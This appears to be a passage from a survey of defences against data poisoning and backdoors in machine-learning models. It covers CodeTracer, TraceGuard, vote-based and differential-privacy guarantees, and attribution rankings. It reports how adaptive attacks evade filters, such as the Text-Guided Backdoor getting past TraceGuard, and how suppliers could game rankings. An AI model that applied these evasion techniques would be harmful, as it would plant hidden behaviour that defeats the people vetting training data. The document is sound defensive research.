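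In the standard set-up, the fine-tuning data contained 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned examples. Even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag 80 clean files, four times the usual number of poisoned ones. The second step limits false positives because the language model can flag only files on the shortlist.

Gao and colleagues tested the tool on eight attacks with three kinds of security flaw, and report high accuracy and few false identifications. They also tried two attacks designed to evade it, in which the attacker knew the fine-tuning data and algorithm, and report that it remained robust. Two attacks are a small sample, though few attribution tools have been tested against any attacks of this kind.

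CodeTracer doesn't test whether a file caused the unsafe completion. A file by an honest programmer who made the same security mistake could match the fingerprint, so an investigator would still need to retrain the model without the file before blaming its author. The tool would also help little when poison doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes, as with the number lists that taught a model to like owls.

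### TraceGuard: filtering before training

A filter must find poison from the data alone, without a bad output to trace. *TraceGuard* looks for relationships that poison might create in a collection of captioned images. For example, it checks whether images that look alike also have similar captions, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It ranks the examples in five ways, looks for those near the top of several rankings, and chooses how many to remove without knowing how much poison there is.

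Using the same rules in all 19 attack set-ups, the defence removed on average 98.4 per cent of the poison and 5.4 per cent of the clean data. But finding most of the poison did not always stop the attack. In one set-up the defence found about 91 per cent of the poison, yet when the researchers deleted only those examples, the attack's success rate fell just from 81 to 79 per cent. Deleting all the poison cut it to 1.6 per cent.

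The researchers then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the filter. The table shows selected results as percentages, with attack success averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Recall | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4 | 100 | 4.2 |
| BadCLIP++, images and text adapted | 8.1 | 1 | 10.2 |
| MP-Nav, original | 94.3 | 100 | 0.7 |
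| MP-Nav, images adapted | 3.9 | 75 | 0.8 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, text adapted | 33.9 | 12.67 | 16.5 |

The filter missed almost all of the adapted BadCLIP++ poison, but that poison was also nearly useless as an attack. The filter's failure against the Text-Guided Backdoor was more serious, as recall fell from 100 to 12.67 per cent and the attack's success after filtering rose about tenfold. Without the filter, the attack's success appeared to rise from 26.5 to 33.9 per cent, but this may be chance because results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 18.9 points). There is no sign that evading the filter weakened the attack.

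The filter also has trouble when nobody is trying to evade it. Replacing one standard version of the image and text encoder with another cut recall for BadCLIP++ from 100 to 1 per cent. On a mixture of clean data from four sources, TraceGuard removed 20 per cent of the examples, including 41 per cent of those from one source and 6 per cent from another. An honest supplier with unusual captions could therefore lose a large part of its data.

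### Does escaping detection weaken the attack?

Several of these papers argue that an attacker who hides the signs of poisoning should also weaken the attack. To change the model, the poison has to push its weights in a particular direction, and the defender looks for signs of that push. The tests of Poison Forensics and FLForensics mostly support this argument, as do TraceGuard's results on BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav.

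But defenders measure only signs of the push. Poison Forensics examines gradients in the last layer after training, and TraceGuard examines relationships between images and captions before training. An attacker only has to hide the sign that the defender measures, which may not be essential to the attack. The Text-Guided Backdoor escaped this way. *UTrace* suggests that its own cosine scores might fail against poison that changes a network's internal features in ways only indirectly related to the attacker's goal.

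A weaker attack may also be enough for some attackers. The FLForensics attacker who kept a 20 per cent success rate would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone trying to get any one malicious program past a detector might accept those odds, but someone who needs the model to misclassify one particular input might not.

The argument doesn't apply to every dishonest supplier either. A supplier who inflates a payment wants a high score and isn't trying to make the model misbehave. Someone who frames an innocent supplier wants the tool to identify that supplier as the culprit. Neither attacker needs to evade traceback to succeed.

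Finally, an experiment can show only that the researchers who ran it failed to find a strong evasion. The unlearning approach looked very robust in 2021, but *UTrace* later described attacks that defeated a related tool.

### A vote that a few poisoned examples can't change

Certified defences come with a guarantee, so defenders don't have to guess how clever the attacker is. According to *UTrace*, most of these defences train many models on altered versions of the training set. The simplest kind divides the data into separate subsets, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

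Suppose a developer assigns each of 50,000 photographs to one of 50 subsets, using a fixed rule that depends only on the photograph. The developer then trains one model on each subset of about 1,000 photographs, with a fixed random seed. On one query, 32 models predict "dog", 14 predict "cat" and 4 predict other labels, so "dog" leads "cat" by 18 votes.

Each poisoned photograph an attacker adds enters one subset and can affect only one model. In the worst case, that model switches from "dog" to "cat", which reduces the lead by two. After eight additions, "dog" still wins by at least 24 to 22, but a ninth could produce a tie at 23. The developer can therefore guarantee this prediction against up to eight added photographs, whatever they contain. Altering an existing photograph may count as two additions, because the altered version can land in a different subset and so affect two models.

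In general, if the winning label has $N_1$ votes and its closest rival has $N_2$, adding fewer than $(N_1-N_2)/2$ training examples cannot change the prediction. This limit varies by query. If "dog" had led by only two votes, adding a single photograph could have forced a tie.

Splitting the training data among 50 models lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's 50-model system was right about 70 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, while ordinary networks exceed 90 per cent. They guaranteed at least half of the system's predictions against nine added images, far fewer than the 500 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 tests of Δ-Influence. With more subsets, each poisoned image affects a smaller share of the models, but the individual models are less accurate, which tends to narrow the margin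 of votes for the winning prediction.

### Limiting the effect of any one example

Differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect personal data, gives a different kind of guarantee. A training procedure $M$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

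The usual way to achieve this is to cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise at every training step. If the datasets differ by $k$ examples, the factor becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a 1 per cent chance of showing some bad behaviour, ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7 per cent. With 50, the limit is above 99 per cent, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. If $\epsilon$ is 1, five poisoned examples are enough to raise the limit above 99 per cent. Many practical versions also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails.

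Stronger protection requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) describe this as a significant drawback in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They instead propose the Conformal Separability Test, a statistical test that compares new data with data from the same source that the developer knows is clean.

One paper proves that if a backdoor attack works, the poisoned data can't be statistically independent of the clean data, and that an efficient test can detect the dependence. This holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In general, however, the test is only guaranteed to do better than guessing. In experiments, its error rates were close to those of the best existing detectors. It missed 1.2 percentage points more of the poison than they did on traffic signs and 0.5 points less on CIFAR. The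 theorem doesn't rank the examples by responsibility, so an investigator can't use it to determine whom to blame.

### A safe prediction can have an unsafe ranking

None of these guarantees protects an attribution ranking. In the dog example, suppose the developer scores each photograph by how much it raises the probability of "dog", averaged over the 50 models. An honest supplier's photograph raises the probability by 20 percentage points in one model and has no effect on the others, so it scores 0.4 points. A dishonest supplier's photograph raises it by 10 points in one other model only, so it scores 0.2. If the dishonest supplier alters the photograph to raise the probability by 30 points in that model, it scores 0.6 and ranks above the honest supplier's.

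This can happen without any vote changing, so the guarantee still holds even though the wrong supplier gets paid. Basing the scores on the final label instead wouldn't help, because with a lead of 18 votes, no single photograph can change the label, and every photograph would have a leave-one-out effect of zero.

Differential privacy comes a little closer, because it limits the leave-one-out effect itself, and so how much credit or blame an example can truly deserve. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, adding or removing one example can change the average probability of any behaviour by at most about 5 percentage points. But all the scores in the dog example are far below that limit, so the limit wouldn't fix their order. An estimated score can also be wrong even when the true effect is small.

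A certified ranking needs a bound on the scores. The TRAK intervals of Li, Li and Chen bound them only against small shifts in the rest of the training data. To protect against a supplier who alters the scored example itself, a certificate would have to cover every change the supplier could make to it, including changes that actually increase its influence.

### How the defences compare

The table gives each defence, including those from earlier sections, the highest grade the evidence supports. A defence with a guarantee may still be weak when the guarantee's conditions aren't met, so the last column matters as much as the grade.

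| Defence | Grade | Evidence and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 3, adaptive | Precision stayed above 94% against a fully informed attacker, but a related unlearning tool later failed |
| GAS with FIT | 3, adaptive | Small losses, against an attacker with limited computer memory |
| FLForensics | 3, adaptive | Worked on strong attacks but missed 35% of participants in a weaker one |
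| CodeTracer | 3, adaptive | Only two adaptive attacks; similarity doesn't prove cause |
| Replaying training steps | 3, adaptive | Stopped a cheating provider, but only in the intervals replayed |
| TraceGuard | 2, new attacks | Same rules for 19 set-ups; one of three attacks got through after adapting |
| UTrace | 2, new attacks | Ten attacks on images, text and malware; few accusations for subtle poison |
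| Δ-Influence | 1, known attacks | Three types of attack, with tuned thresholds |
| Datamodel search for backdoors | 1, known attacks | Eight standard backdoors; depends on subset size |
| RepT | 1, known attacks | Planted harmful answers and a fixed trigger |
| Memory check on training logs | 1, known attacks | Caught every attack published by 2023, but not later ones |
| Priority-based Shapley payments | 1, known attacks | Simulated market with a correct record of origins |
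| Gradient filter behind SafeTulu | None for poison | Nobody had crafted the data to cause harm |
| Partition and vote | 4, guarantee | Protects a predicted label against a few added examples |
| Differential privacy | 4, guarantee | Limits the effect of a few examples on any outcome |
| Conformal Separability Test | 4, guarantee | Detects working backdoor attacks better than guessing |
| TRAK intervals | 4, guarantee | Cover small shifts in the other data, not changes to the scored example |
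| Clustering copies before valuation | 4, guarantee | Copying gains nothing if the clusters stay the same |
| Adding up single-example values | 4, guarantee | Prevents gains from moving examples between accounts, but not from copying |
| Truth-Shapley | 4, guarantee | Discourages misreporting during valuation, but not account splitting |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 4, guarantee | Proves that the declared training took place, even if the data contain poison |
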